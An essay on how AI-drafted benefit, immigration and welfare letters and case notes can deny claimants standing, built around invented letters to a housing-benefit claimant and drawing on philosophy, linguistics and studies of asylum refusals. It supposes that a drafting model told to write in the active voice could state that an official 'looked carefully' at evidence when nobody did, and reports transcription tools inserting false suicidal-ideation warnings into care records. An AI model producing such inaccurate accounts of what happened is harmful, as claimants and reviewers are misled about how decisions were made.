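# Administrative objectification in AI-drafted welfare, immigration and benefit decisions

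## Decision letters, case notes and the language models that draft them

Administrative objectification means treating a person in official text as an item to be processed rather than as someone who can speak, give reasons and make claims. It might occur in the decision letters that welfare, immigration and benefit offices send, which tell people the outcome of their case and usually the reasons and how to appeal. It might also occur in case notes, the internal records that officials keep on each person and that later officials read and rely on. Some offices now use language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise case files and draft some of this text.

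The worry is that AI-drafted decision letters and case notes can deny claimants, applicants and asylum seekers their standing even when no word is offensive. Standing here means a person's recognised authority to make claims on an office, get an answer and demand reasons. Lawyers use the word more narrowly to mean the right to bring a case to court.

The three letters below are inventions. In each of them an office stops the same woman's housing benefit from the same date.

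> Letter A (invented)
>
> Case 4471-B has been reviewed. It was determined that the required evidence was not received. Entitlement has been terminated with effect from 3 March. The case will be closed. Any appeal must be submitted within 28 days.

> Letter B (invented)
>
> Dear Ms Osei, I have stopped your housing benefit from 3 March. You told us on 10 February that your employer had closed and could not send the payslip. I did not accept this because you did not send the bank statement I asked for instead. You can appeal within 28 days.

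> Letter C (invented)
>
> Dear Ms Osei, We understand how difficult this time must be for you. We have carefully considered your situation. We are sorry to tell you that we have stopped your housing benefit from 3 March. You are important to us. You can appeal within 28 days.

Ms Osei cannot tell from Letter A which document the office wanted, who decided the matter or whether anybody took note of what she said in February. She can answer Letter B, although it is hardly kind and the official's reasoning may be poor. She can send the bank statement, object that nobody asked her for one, or argue that an employer's closure is explanation enough. Letter C is the politest of the three and would come first in a ranking by warmth, but it gives her no more to respond to than Letter A does.

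*You reap what you code* (Mears and Howes, 2023), a study of Universal Credit (Britain's main working-age benefit) for the Child Poverty Action Group, sets out what the law requires of decision notices from the Department for Work and Pensions. A notice must mention the right of appeal and the right to a written statement of reasons. Claimants must normally ask the department to reconsider a decision before appealing to a tribunal, but that rule applies only if the notice explained it.

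### Four features of the wording

The features at issue are references to a person by case number, passive verbs with no stated agent, processing verbs and boilerplate. Each has harmless uses, so the definitions need some care.

Agencies use case numbers because two claimants can share a name and a file needs a label. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a Canadian child welfare agency whose service plans list a unique reference number for each family, along with objectives, activities, reasons and deadlines. The objectives in those plans still name the person. In Letter A, the number replaces the person. The office has reviewed "Case 4471-B", and Ms Osei is not mentioned, even as "you". Putting the number in the corner of the page, above "Dear Ms Osei", would avoid this.

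An agentless passive is a passive clause that leaves out who acted, as in "your claim was refused". Letter A contains six of them in five sentences (reviewed, determined, received, terminated, closed, submitted). The last one leaves out Ms Osei, who is the person who would appeal. Pullum (2010), in *Fear and Loathing of the English Passive*, calls this construction the short passive and says it implies that someone or something is responsible without specifying who or what. Pullum objects more broadly to critics who blame the passive for every evasion, often without being able to recognise one. A passive clause can name the actor, as in "Your claim was refused by the housing team", while an active one can hide the decision even better than a short passive does. "Your entitlement ended on 3 March" is active, but the benefit seems to have ended without anyone deciding to end it.

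Readers can often tell who acted even when a sentence doesn't name the actor. In *Någon särskild ansökan behöver inte göras*, Tolvanen studied web pages that the Finnish and Swedish pension authorities published in 2012 and found that agentless passives tended to refer to the authority itself. A reader who learns that a pension "is paid" knows who pays it. Writers frequently drop the actor because it is obvious or irrelevant, and Tolvanen does not treat impersonal wording as a fault in itself. But those pages give general information, whereas a decision letter reports a judgement about one person. Ms Osei can guess that the housing office "determined" something, but not that an official heard her explanation, weighed it and rejected it for lack of a bank statement. Letter B makes this clear by saying "I did not accept this".

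Nominalisation has a similar effect. It expresses an action as a noun, so that "we terminated your entitlement" becomes "termination of entitlement". A writer can remove every passive from Letter A and still make it more impersonal: "Termination of entitlement took effect on 3 March following non-receipt of evidence." Real letters do this in plainer words. Mears and Howes reproduce the wording of a Universal Credit overpayment letter in which the department wants £1,457.06 back "because of changes to your account", followed by a list of headings such as housing, children and take-home pay. The noun "changes" does not specify what changed, when, or who changed it, although the department holds a fuller calculation internally. Nominalisation is not in itself a sign of bad faith. *The language of critical discourse analysis* (Billig, 2008) examines how scholars who criticise the habit write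 themselves, and the word "nominalisation" is itself an example of it.

Processing verbs, usually "process", "close" and "dispose of", present a person or claim as material moving through a system. Sociologists have used the image without malice since at least Hasenfeld's *People Processing Organizations* (1972), and a promise to process a form within ten days harms nobody. The problem arises when the verb replaces a more exact one. According to the scorecard published with CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2023), the department's concept of "claim closure" hides five distinct legal mechanisms for making a decision, each with different duties for the department and different rights for claimants. Someone told only that a claim is "closed" therefore cannot tell what kind of decision to challenge. CPAG recommended that the department remove it from its systems and guidance.

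Boilerplate is standard wording that an office reuses across cases whatever their facts. It is the only feature Letters A and C share. It does harm when it replaces the reasons for a decision. "We have carefully considered your situation", for example, could be sent to anyone, even if nobody had considered their situation. Some boilerplate belongs in every letter, especially the paragraph on how to appeal, and a standard paragraph that a lawyer has checked is safer than an improvised one.

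A Universal Credit letter in Mears and Howes shows that objectification has little to do with the passive voice. It begins, "We have decided that you have failed the habitual residence test." The sentence is active, names "we" as the decider and addresses the claimant as "you". The next line is about not having demonstrated a qualifying right to reside, and it is followed by an index of residence rights and a general account of how the department decides such cases. The letter does not tell the claimant which facts the department found, what evidence it used or which of the rights it looked at. One claimant said of the department's letters in general, "It looks like a copy paste form that someone has filled".

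### What a language model does when it drafts

A language model is a program that estimates what text is likely to come next. Its developers run it over an enormous body of writing and adjust its internal numbers until its estimates fit the way that writing continues. To draft text, the program uses everything written so far to give every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "Your claim has been", the likely continuations include "approved", "refused" and "closed". A second round of training, on instructions and suitable replies, makes the program respond to a request instead of just extending it.

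No step in that loop retrieves Ms Osei's file, so facts about her can enter the draft only through the text that a person or another program gives the model. If that text leaves something out, the model may fill the gap with whatever usually goes there. A model's general ability also doesn't settle whether it is fit to draft letters to citizens. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a Dutch evaluation of more than 30 models for government use, argues that a score of 88% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, is of little use to an official trying to decide this.

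A case usually starts with an interview or application, followed by notes, a ruling and then a letter. A language model can be used at four points in this process.

A language model can summarise an interview or a file. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that condenses asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more.

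Government Transformation's news report *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* covers research in 17 English and Scottish local authorities. It describes tools that record and transcribe social workers' conversations, then draft case notes and statutory assessments.

A language model can draft the reasoned decision itself from the case notes and the rules. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Home Office minister Norris (2026) ruled out using the interview summariser to decide claims and stated that officials must read all the evidence.

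A language model can also write the letter after an official has decided the case. The model may play no part in the official's reasoning but still determine how much of it reaches the recipient.

At each point the model is one component of a drafting system, which also includes the instructions, the templates, the source records and any human review that follows. Much of what a draft says depends on these other components. An instruction to summarise "concisely, in neutral official language" will probably push a draft towards Letter A, while an instruction to list every explanation the claimant gave, with the official's answer to each, pushes it towards Letter B. Outsiders cannot always find out which kind of instruction an office uses. In the campaign briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) report that the Home Office has refused to disclose the instructions behind its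 interview summaries.

Templates are blunter, since information that doesn't fit the format may never reach the file. If a form has a box for "Evidence received: yes/no", there is nowhere to record that Ms Osei's employer has closed. Social workers already have tools that fit summaries to a format they choose. A practitioner's account from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care and protection, describes summaries with action points that workers can easily copy into any case management system.

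Past documents shape a draft most directly, and a well-documented example is the Department for Education's *Correspondence Drafter*. It drafts replies to general enquiries on matters such as school admissions, not benefit decisions, but a benefit office could build a similar system. An official pastes in the incoming email, and software searches the department's "standard lines", the approved wording in its briefing packs. The software converts each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages of similar meaning. The closest matches go to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which turns them into a reply. The official can adjust the tone and intended audience, edit the draft, and check it again when copying it into a new email.

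Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It appeals to offices because the model stays close to approved text and is less likely to invent things. It also means that letters are built from boilerplate. A tone setting could plausibly turn Letter A into Letter C, but it could not produce Letter B, which depends on what Ms Osei said on 10 February and on a bank statement she did not send, because no standard line contains either.

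### How a summary becomes a reason

Officials carried wording from one document into the next long before language models summarised any of them. *Asylum Decisions as Performances* (Bodström, 2020) compares 44 Finnish asylum refusals with the interview records behind them. In Finland, the interviewer writes down the questions and answers, and the applicant checks the record with an interpreter's help and signs it. The immigration service then draws on the record for its decision, condensing ten or more pages of interview into a retelling that runs from less than a page to a few pages.

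In 20 of the 44 decisions, the service faulted the applicant's account as general, superficial or imprecise. It told a man whom Bodström calls Faisal that his account of threats from a militia was "superficial and lacks a sense of a personal experience". But the interview record shows that Faisal answered every question about the threatening letter he had found at his business, and mentioned that it bore a logo, a signature and a stamp. The interviewer moved on without asking him to describe any of them, and the decision then treated the missing detail as a defect in his story. Bodström collected the documents from applicants who mostly thought their refusals wrong, so the share of 20 in 44 may not hold for Finnish refusals at large, but Faisal's case still shows how thin questioning can become a reason for refusal.

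Material can also be lost earlier, when officials record what an applicant says. In *How the officials' styles of recording the asylum seekers' statements in reports* (2011), Isabel Gómez Díez compared recordings of Belgian asylum hearings with the officials' written reports and the eventual decisions. Officials with one particular style of questioning and note-taking left out parts of the spoken story that mattered to the assessment. They were working between 2004 and 2007, without language models.

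With a model in the chain, Ms Osei's case might go like this (the example is again invented). She telephones on 10 February and explains that her employer has shut and nobody is left to send the payslip. The model summarises the call as "Claimant has not provided payslip", and an official or a second model then writes "Required evidence not received" in the case note. Both statements are true, but they leave out her explanation. The ruling is based on the note and the letter on the ruling, so she is sent Letter A even though nobody chose to ignore her. Somebody would have to return to the call to recover her explanation, because improving the letter's tone can't restore it.

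Internal wording can also reach the recipient unchanged. Mears and Howes reconstruct a Universal Credit message in which an official answered a claimant's dispute about earnings by pasting in a colleague's finding. The pasted text still referred to its reader in the third person, mentioning "what the claimant thinks we should be using". Messages of this kind came without a statement of appeal rights.

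It is harder to say how much a generated summary influences the official who reads it. The summaries in the Home Office pilot had no references to the transcript, which some users said limited the time they saved. None of the officials interviewed for the evaluation felt that a summary had influenced a decision. Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers read the generated text before they decide, so it shapes the information they see. The eleven interviews are weak evidence against that objection because they relied on people to assess their own susceptibility. The duty to read all the evidence would be a stronger reply, if officials follow it under time pressure.

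### Wrong outcomes, false statements and insults

All three letters announce the same decision to stop Ms Osei's benefit, and that decision was correct if the law required the bank statement. An official can reach the right result in a letter that gives the recipient nothing to answer. Officials can also reason openly with the recipient and get the law wrong, as the writer of Letter B perhaps did. In practice the two problems make each other worse. Advisers regularly report wrong habitual residence decisions to CPAG, and a letter without findings of fact makes the mistake hard to locate.

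False statements are a more familiar worry about AI drafting. CARE (2026), summarising research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, reported that transcription tools had put erroneous warnings of suicidal ideation into people's care records. Anyone who compares such a record with the conversation can see the error. A fact-checker would pass Letter A, however, because every sentence in it is accurate as far as it goes. The distinction is not always sharp. The Ada Lovelace Institute's concern, as quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, is with new ways for official records to misrepresent people's experiences, and a summary that drops the reason for a missing payslip arguably does that without containing anything untrue.

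Insults are easier to identify than omissions. The overpayment letter in Mears and Howes comes close to an insult when it places the recipient "in a minority of people" who have received money they were not entitled to. Most readers would find this hurtful, and a claimant could quote the line in a complaint. Ms Osei could find no such line in Letter A, so she would have to complain that her explanation is missing from it.

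## Whether impersonal language can deny a person standing

A sceptical manager at the housing office might concede that Ms Osei's explanation is missing from Letter A and still deny that the wording did her any wrong. Perhaps somebody filed her call badly, or reasoned badly, and either would be a fault whatever the letter sounded like. Anyone who thinks the wording itself can wrong her needs an argument, which goes roughly like this:

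1. An office owes the people it decides about recognition as people who can make claims on it.
2. Decision letters and case notes are where the office gives that recognition or withholds it.
3. Some ways of wording a letter or note withhold it.
4. So an office can wrong a person in a text that contains nothing offensive.

The claim about wording is the weakest of these. Most of the material for it comes from philosophers and linguists writing about other subjects, such as pornography, newspapers and university regulations, so their conclusions need some adapting before they apply to a housing benefit letter.

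### What an office owes the person it decides about

Few defenders of benefit offices would deny that recipients can make claims on them, since rights of appeal would otherwise be pointless. It is harder to say what recognising someone as able to make claims involves. Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) gives a detailed philosophical answer, starting with the example of a man standing on your foot. You might get him to move by making him see that you are in pain and that less pain would be better, which is a reason any bystander could give him. Or you might tell him to get off because it is your foot. You would then be making a demand with the authority to do so, and he would be answerable to you if he ignored it. Darwall calls such reasons second-personal because one person addresses them to another and they depend on the relationship between the two.

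Darwall had already distinguished two kinds of respect in a 1977 paper. Appraisal respect is thinking well of somebody's character or work. Recognition respect is giving proper weight in one's decisions to the fact that somebody is a person. An official may think Ms Osei is disorganised or a liar and still owe her recognition respect. Sympathy differs from both, since people can care a great deal about a small child's welfare without giving the child any say in it. Letter C expresses that kind of care for Ms Osei.

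When the office asked for a bank statement, it treated her as somebody who could understand a demand and answer for not meeting it. In Letter A, the office holds her responsible for that failure, but she cannot hold the office to account because she cannot see how it judged her explanation.

Darwall is describing moral equals, whereas a benefit exists only because a statute created it. Somebody who fails the statutory test has no claim to the money, but she can still claim a proper answer to her application. The duty to give reasons, which a later section covers, is one legal form of that claim.

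It is less obvious that recognition happens in letters and notes. Suppose an official spent forty minutes on the phone with Ms Osei, heard her out, explained the rule and then sent Letter A. The letter would be curt, and she would have little to quote at a tribunal, but it would be odd to say that the office had treated her as a thing. The text matters more when there is less other contact. Many recipients never speak to the person who decides, and in the Finnish asylum cases that Bodström studied, the immigration service drew on the written interview record. An office that uses a drafting system for both the note and the letter moves still more of its dealings with recipients into text. The claim is therefore much stronger for offices that deal with people mainly in writing.

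### Which features of objectification fit a letter

Darwall explains what Ms Osei loses when an office ignores her claim. To call that loss objectification, one must also show that the office treats her as a thing. Nussbaum's *Objectification* (1995) lists seven ways of treating a person as a thing. The essay is mainly about sex, but it also applies the list to factory workers, slaves and children. Rae Langton added three more features in 2009, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification* sets out. The last column below applies all ten to official text, which neither philosopher was discussing.

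| Feature | Treating a person as | Fit with a decision letter or case note |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | a tool for one's own purposes | Poor. An office might close cases to meet a target, but the wording would seldom show it. |
| Denial of autonomy | lacking self-determination | Good. The letter reports what will happen to her and none of her choices. |
| Inertness | lacking agency, perhaps also activity | Good. The note omits what she did about the missing payslip. |
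| Fungibility | interchangeable with others | Good. The same paragraph would suit any claimant. |
| Violability | something one may break or break into | None. A decision may expose her to injury, but the wording does not. |
| Ownership | something one can own, buy or sell | None. |
| Denial of subjectivity | having experiences and feelings that need not count | Good. An asylum refusal leaves out what the applicant feared. |
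| Reduction to body (Langton) | identical with her body or its parts | Poor, except perhaps in disability assessments. |
| Reduction to appearance (Langton) | mattering mainly for how she looks | Poor. A note that a claimant "looked well" comes close. |
| Silencing (Langton) | silent, or unable to speak | Good. Nothing she told the office appears. |

Instrumentality fits poorly here, which is awkward for anyone who wants to borrow Nussbaum's list. Nussbaum thinks that using people as tools is especially bad and that other kinds of abuse tend to follow from it. Philosophers have argued over this, and *Understanding Objectification* (Papadaki, 2012) is about whether instrumental treatment is a special wrong at all. But an office that stops Ms Osei's benefit isn't normally using her for anything. If Letter A objectifies her, it does so without the feature that Nussbaum finds most troubling.

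Nussbaum also gives denial of autonomy and denial of subjectivity a special place, but for a different reason. They matter only when the "thing" is really a person, not an object such as a ballpoint pen, and they consist largely in failing to do something one owes to persons. In Nussbaum's account, slave owners find it easy to stop asking what another person wants and how an action will affect her. An official who writes "required evidence not received" after Ms Osei's call has failed to ask a similar kind of question, though the two wrongs are enormously different.

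Fungibility is the feature that most obviously fits boilerplate, and it is also the least clearly wrong. Nussbaum points out that a person may value each piece of a silver cutlery set for its own sake and still regard the pieces as exchangeable. She finds fungibility the only feature clearly compatible with treating someone as autonomous, provided the exchange is with other autonomous people, and she connects it with an ideal of democratic equality. Two claimants with the same facts should get the same decision, so to that extent a benefit office ought to treat them as interchangeable. "We have carefully considered your situation" is wrong because it makes Ms Osei interchangeable with people whose facts are different.

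An institution can objectify people without treating them as inert. In Marx's account of factory work, as Nussbaum retells it, employers treat workers as fungible and deny their autonomy, but don't treat them as inert, because the workers' activity is what employers want from them. Benefit claimants can be in a similar position. They upload documents, attend appointments and report changes, and a file may record all of this activity without recording what the claimant had to say about it.

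Whether a letter objectifies someone can't be judged from a single clause. Nussbaum gives the example of resting one's head on a lover's stomach. This uses him as a pillow, but it does no harm if he doesn't mind and is generally treated as more than a pillow in their relationship. A case number at the head of Letter B is harmless for much the same reason. Nussbaum calls objectification a loose cluster term and declines to say whether one feature is enough or several are necessary.

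The essay also offers a way to criticise a text without knowing its writer's mind. Nussbaum borrows the literary critic Wayne Booth's idea of an implied author, meaning the outlook that a text as a whole embodies, which may differ from the actual writer's. This is useful for machine-drafted letters, because a reader can ask what relation between office and claimant the finished letter presupposes without having to show that the language model, or the official who approved its draft, held any attitude to Ms Osei. However, Booth had novels in mind, and a letter assembled by three departments and a piece of software may not have a single outlook. Letter C, for example, opens with sympathy and ends in a curt, official tone.

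### Whether officials must see recipients as less than human

Psychologists who study dehumanisation usually start with the person who dehumanises. In *Dehumanization* (2006), Haslam distinguished two ways of denying someone's humanity. Animalistic dehumanisation denies people what separates humans from animals, such as rationality, refinement and self-control, making them seem coarse or childish. Mechanistic dehumanisation denies them what is typical of human nature, such as warmth, emotional depth and individuality, making them seem like objects or automata. Haslam argued that both can occur without hatred or conflict and that dehumanisation is an everyday occurrence.

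Letter A looks like mechanistic dehumanisation in Haslam's sense, unlike a politician's description of migrants as a swarm, which is animalistic. Haslam's marks of mechanistic dehumanisation include passivity and fungibility, so they closely resemble Nussbaum's list. But Haslam's theory is about how people perceive each other, and Letter A is poor evidence of how anybody perceived Ms Osei.

In *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021), Harriet Over doubts that people harm others because they see them as less than human. Propagandists who call a group vermin also call its members traitors, criminals and schemers, accusations that only make sense against humans. Over also criticises Haslam's two categories for leaving out jealousy, spite and dishonesty, which are also human traits. Defenders of the research have replied that Over attacks a theory they don't hold. They suggest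 several ways dehumanisation might lead to harm, such as by weakening empathy or making people quicker to blame, and some of them study how people use it to excuse harm afterwards.

Over's objection is strong in a benefit or asylum office, whoever is right about genocide. An official who suspects Ms Osei of inventing the closed employer assumes she has a motive and a plan. The Finnish officials who called Faisal's account of militia threats "superficial" thought he might be making it up, which only a person can do. If administrative objectification required officials to see recipients as things, it would probably be much rarer than critics suppose.

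Dehumanisation can instead be defined by what the office does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dehumanisation describes a harms-based approach, on which dehumanising someone means treating them in a way that harms or diminishes their humanity. It doesn't require believing that they are less than human. Letter A can therefore be dehumanising even if a considerate official sends it on a busy afternoon, or if a drafting system produces it, regardless of what a language model perceives.

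A critic who gives up claims about attitudes has to identify a harm other than the loss of the benefit, which Ms Osei would have suffered even if the letter had been perfectly worded. The best candidate, drawn from Darwall, is that she can no longer hold the office to account for how it dealt with her claim. A later section reviews the experimental evidence on whether impersonal wording also changes how readers regard her.

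The definition also distinguishes disbelief from objectification. "We do not accept that your employer closed, because its website was still taking orders on 20 February" is hostile and might be mistaken, but it treats her as someone who made a claim. She could reply that nobody had taken the website down.

### The case for impersonal offices

Some of the wording that critics dislike comes from an ideal with considerable merit. *Economy and Society*, published after the sociologist Max Weber died in 1920, describes officials who decide "without regard for persons", applying the same rules to everyone and keeping love and hatred out of official business. Weber wrote that bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it is "dehumanised", by which he meant the removal of personal feeling from official work. The older alternative was a lord who might or might not help a petitioner, depending on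 his sympathy, favour or gratitude.

Paul du Gay's *In Praise of Bureaucracy* (2000) defends impersonal administration on moral grounds, against critics such as Zygmunt Bauman, who had argued that bureaucratic procedure strips officials of moral responsibility. For du Gay, setting aside one's own enthusiasms, faith and friendships to treat cases alike is itself an ethical discipline, and a hard one to learn. Claimants have good reason to want an official who has learned it, especially if they are difficult to like or their landlord is the official's cousin.

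Case numbers can serve the same purpose. An official who sees the name Osei may guess at the claimant's family origin, and perhaps her religion, before reading the evidence. A case number such as 4471-B gives less basis for guessing. This is a strong reason to hide the name while someone assesses the claim, but not to leave it off the letter, which goes out after the decision and which Ms Osei knows is about her.

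Standard wording also protects people. If officials wrote every letter from scratch, articulate claimants would probably get fuller and more careful ones. A drafting system that adjusts its tone to each recipient could bring back the unequal treatment that standard paragraphs were meant to prevent, and this would be hard to notice because each recipient sees only their own letter.

Impersonal wording may be tactful. Simpson, Mayr and Statham, discussing rules and regulations in *Critical linguistics*, propose that the greater the difference in power, the more direct a command can be. Someone who writes the rules for a swimming club, in their example, has only an artificial sort of authority and must avoid sounding curt. "Forms should be returned by Friday" is vaguer than "Send the form by Friday" about who has to do what, but it is also less bossy. An office that removed every impersonal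 phrase from its letters might sound more domineering.

Another invented letter puts the argument about wording under more pressure than any of these points:

> Letter D (invented)
>
> Case 4471-B. Housing benefit has been stopped from 3 March. The claimant's explanation of 10 February, that the employer had closed and could not send the payslip, was considered but not accepted, because the bank statement requested instead was not received. The decision can be appealed within 28 days.

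Letter D has the case number, passive verbs and cold tone of Letter A, and it refers to Ms Osei in the third person even though it is addressed to her. Yet she can do almost everything with it that she can do with Letter B, and far more than she can do with the warmer Letter C. So an impersonal style is neither necessary nor sufficient for denying someone standing, and opponents of the argument can say that the wrong was always the failure to give reasons.

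They are mostly right. Weber would have agreed, since he held that every act of bureaucratic administration has behind it, in principle, a system of reasons that people can debate. Letter A fails Weber's own standard of impersonal administration, and Letter D meets it.

Wording still matters. Writing to a claimant about "the claimant" is discourteous, though this is minor compared with losing her reasons. More seriously, wording can hide that a reason is missing. "The required evidence was not received" looks like a reason, and a busy reviewer will probably accept it as one. "You did not send the payslip" invites the question of why she didn't, and somebody may then remember the phone call. Linguists have argued for nearly fifty years about how much grammar contributes to such effects.

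### The linguists' dispute over passives and nouns

The dispute began with *Language and control* by Fowler, Hodge, Kress and Trew (1979), a collection of studies of newspapers, printed rules, interviews and greeting cards. They argued that choosing a passive over an active verb, or a noun over a verb, often serves somebody's interests, whether or not the writer intends it. In a set of regulations about university applications, for example, they wrote that the passive permits "a discreet silence about who if anyone might refuse to admit the applicant".

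Part of their argument is that turning verbs into nouns loses information. The ordinary rules of English let a headline writer turn "Police attack protesters" into "Attack on protesters", but a reader who sees only the second headline cannot tell who attacked. Similarly, an official can turn "Ms Osei rang to say that her employer had closed and could not send the payslip" into "non-receipt of evidence", and someone who reads only that note cannot tell who rang or why the payslip was missing.

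Theo van Leeuwen later built a much larger inventory of the ways English writers include people in a text or leave them out. *The representation of social actors* (1996) starts with what happens to people in a text and only then turns to the grammatical forms that bring it about, because grammar and social reality fit each other badly. In "People of Asian descent say they received a sudden cold-shoulder from neighbours", the people of Asian descent are the grammatical agents of "received", although it was the neighbours who shunned them.

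Several of its categories describe Letter A. Van Leeuwen calls it *suppression* when a text mentions an action but never the person who did it, and *backgrounding* when the person appears elsewhere in the text and the reader can make the connection. Letter A suppresses the official. *Name obscuration* replaces a name with a letter or number, as in "Mr X" or "Case 4471-B". *Functionalisation* refers to people by what they do, so a woman becomes a "claimant", and van Leeuwen's own examples include "payee". *Impersonalisation* represents people with words that do not refer to human beings, as when "entitlement has been terminated" stands in for what happened to Ms Osei.

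In a further category, radical exclusion, the writer leaves out both the people and what they did, so the text contains no trace of either. A reader of "protesters were killed" can ask who killed them, but a reader of Letter A could not tell that there had been a telephone call. Van Leeuwen concludes that analysts can detect radical exclusion only by comparing different accounts of the same events.

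The chapter's main example is a 1990 feature in the *Sydney Morning Herald* about immigration to Australia. The journalist referred to immigrants generically 48% of the time, against 15% for "us" Australians. He or she backgrounded immigrants in 17% of cases when discussing racism abroad and in 36% when discussing Australian policy. The journalist also impersonalised immigrants eighteen times, often as quantities such as "levels", but rarely did this to other groups. Van Leeuwen chose this single article as an example of discourse based on fear of immigrants, and he warns against making great claims for counts. He also accepts that some exclusions are innocent, because readers already know the details.

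Van Leeuwen explains the amount of impersonal language in bureaucracy by calling bureaucracy a form of organisation "constituted on the denial of responsibility", but gives no evidence for this. Weber describes an official with a defined job, a superior and a file that others can inspect, all of which make responsibility easier to trace than it was at a lord's court. Only some offices fit that description, and readers can't tell which from grammar alone.

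In 2008 Billig argued that the analysts use the same impersonal constructions they criticise. When Fowler and his colleagues warned about formal style, they wrote that two constructions "are almost invariably found to be prevalent", without saying who found them. Norman Fairclough, a leading figure in the field, described nominalisation as "the exclusion of Participants in clauses", a noun phrase that doesn't say who does the excluding. Billig also lists terms such as "genericisation", which van Leeuwen uses too, as examples. He admits that he uses passives himself.

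Analysts call nominalisation a process that turns verbs into nouns, but Billig shows that they rarely specify which process they mean. It could be a writer thinking of a verb and then writing a noun, or it could be the slow history by which English acquired a word like "reference". Fowler and his colleagues conceded as much about "responsibility", which is an ordinary dictionary word, and denied that the writer of the rules they were analysing had gone through any sequence of changes. So when an auditor finds "termination of entitlement" in a letter, the phrase does not show that anyone turned "we terminated" into something vaguer. A language model certainly need not have started from the plainer version.

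In one of the meanings that Billig separates, one text describes an action with a verb and a person, and the writer of a second text repeats the description as a noun. Drafting systems can do this when they turn a call transcript into a summary, and the summary into a note. This meaning is easier to identify because the earlier text still exists, so anyone with access to both texts can see what was left out and at which stage.

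Billig mentions critics who think nominalisation harmless in some contexts, but he does not refute Fowler's group. He accepts that passives and nominalisations let writers convey less information, and asks analysts to heed their own warnings when they write. Three of them replied in the same journal. Fairclough began his reply by praising Billig for putting the cat among the pigeons, then wondered whether he should use such metaphors, since people often use metaphors to manipulate others. He seems to imply that almost any feature of language would be suspect if the possibility of abuse were enough to make it so. Teun van Dijk attributed the problem to particular cases of abuse, and Billig answered that it was broader than that. Fairclough added two more pages in *A brief response to Billig*. Five years later, in *Social science’s usage is preventing the discipline speaking truth unto power*,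 Billig (2013) allowed that jargon need not be a problem in itself. He objected to social scientists writing about things where they should have described people, both the powerful and the powerless.

The exchange weakens the claim that passives reveal a writer's motive more than the claim that they leave out information. Professors who had spent their careers warning against these forms kept using them, presumably from habit. An official who writes "it was determined" may also be writing from habit, and a model reproduces the phrase because it is common in official documents. In either case, Ms Osei still lacks the information she needs.

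### Hiding the official and hiding the recipient

A sentence can hide the official who acted or the person whose case it is, and much of the argument about passives fails to distinguish them. The example sentences below are again invented.

| Wording | Is the official visible? | Is Ms Osei visible? |
|---|---|---|
| "I stopped your benefit because you did not send the statement." | Yes | Yes |
| "Your benefit was stopped because you did not send the statement." | No | Yes |
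| "I have closed Case 4471-B." | Yes | No |
| "Case 4471-B was closed following non-receipt of evidence." | No | No |

Both passive sentences omit the official, but only one omits Ms Osei, and it does so through the case number and the noun "non-receipt" rather than the passive. An agentless passive omits the recipient only when the action was hers, as with the appeal in Letter A.

"The required evidence was not received" is more deceptive. Putting it in the active voice gives "We did not receive the required evidence", which identifies the office as the agent but still leaves out Ms Osei. She is missing because the verb "receive" describes the event from the office's side. A style guide that bans passives would improve this sentence without helping her.

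Hiding the official is often fairly harmless. Recipients usually know which office wrote to them, as readers of the Finnish and Swedish pension pages did, and there are decent reasons not to print a junior official's name on a refusal. But it can also shift blame on to the recipient. The finding that Faisal's account was superficial mentioned him but not the interviewer, who had never asked for the details.

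It is also not enough for a letter to mention the recipient. In the habitual residence letter that Mears and Howes reproduce, the claimant is the subject of a verb, but the only action attributed to her is failing. In Langton's terms, she is present but silent. Unlike the Universal Credit letter, Letters B and D present the claimant as someone who said something and give the office's answer to it.

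Drafting systems raise a problem that the linguists of 1979 had no reason to consider. An office could instruct a model to rewrite its letters in the active voice, with "I" for the official and "you" for the claimant. Given Letter A, the model might produce "I looked carefully at your evidence and decided to stop your benefit." If the official merely approved a draft after a few seconds, that sentence describes careful consideration that never happened, whereas the original passive was evasive but true. The active version is honest only if the office can name someone who did what the verb describes.

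Case notes need slightly different treatment because they are written for colleagues, not the recipient, so officials can hardly avoid the third person. They also write in fragments. The note "Rang 10 Feb, says employer shut, can't get payslip" has no name and no subject for its first verb, but any colleague who opens the file will learn that the recipient gave an explanation and what it was.

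## What counts of grammar find in human-written and model-written text

In most of the counts, language models do not share Letter A's heavy use of agentless passives. One might expect them to, because they reproduce what is common in their training text and official prose is full of passives. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in the Department for Education's correspondence tool, uses agentless passives about half as often as people do, but uses nominalisations about twice as often.

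Those two rates come from fiction, news, blogs and similar writing. To tell whether a drafting system makes benefit letters worse, an auditor would also want the same counts for letters that officials wrote unaided. Neither Bodström's count of refusals nor van Leeuwen's newspaper percentages provide those counts, though child-welfare case notes are somewhat closer to what the auditor would want.

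### How caseworkers write about families

*Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2022) analysed 9,719 case-note entries about 310 families at an agency in the American Midwest. The notes came from a team that helps parents get their children back from foster care. Prosecutors, judges and the parents' lawyers can all see the notes, which probably makes the writers more careful than a benefits official making notes on a phone call.

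To study who holds power in these cases, Saxena and colleagues used a list of 1,737 verbs, each marked for whether its subject or its object has more power. Software picked out the subject, verb and object of each sentence and raised or lowered each party's score accordingly. Among families with ten or fewer contacts with the agency, birth parents scored highest. Among those with 11 to 40 contacts, foster parents scored highest and caseworkers second. Among those with more than 40, foster parents again scored highest, with birth parents second. The researchers concluded that this complicates the popular view that caseworkers hold most of the power.

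The scores probably reflect the choice of verbs more than the power people actually have. In one of the paper's examples, a mother "refused to speak with worker" and shrugged at questions. The method gives her a high power score and the worker a lower one, but in a child-welfare case her silence could easily count against her. Similarly, "The claimant refused to provide a payslip" would give Ms Osei a high power score, though it would be one of the most damaging things an official could write about her.

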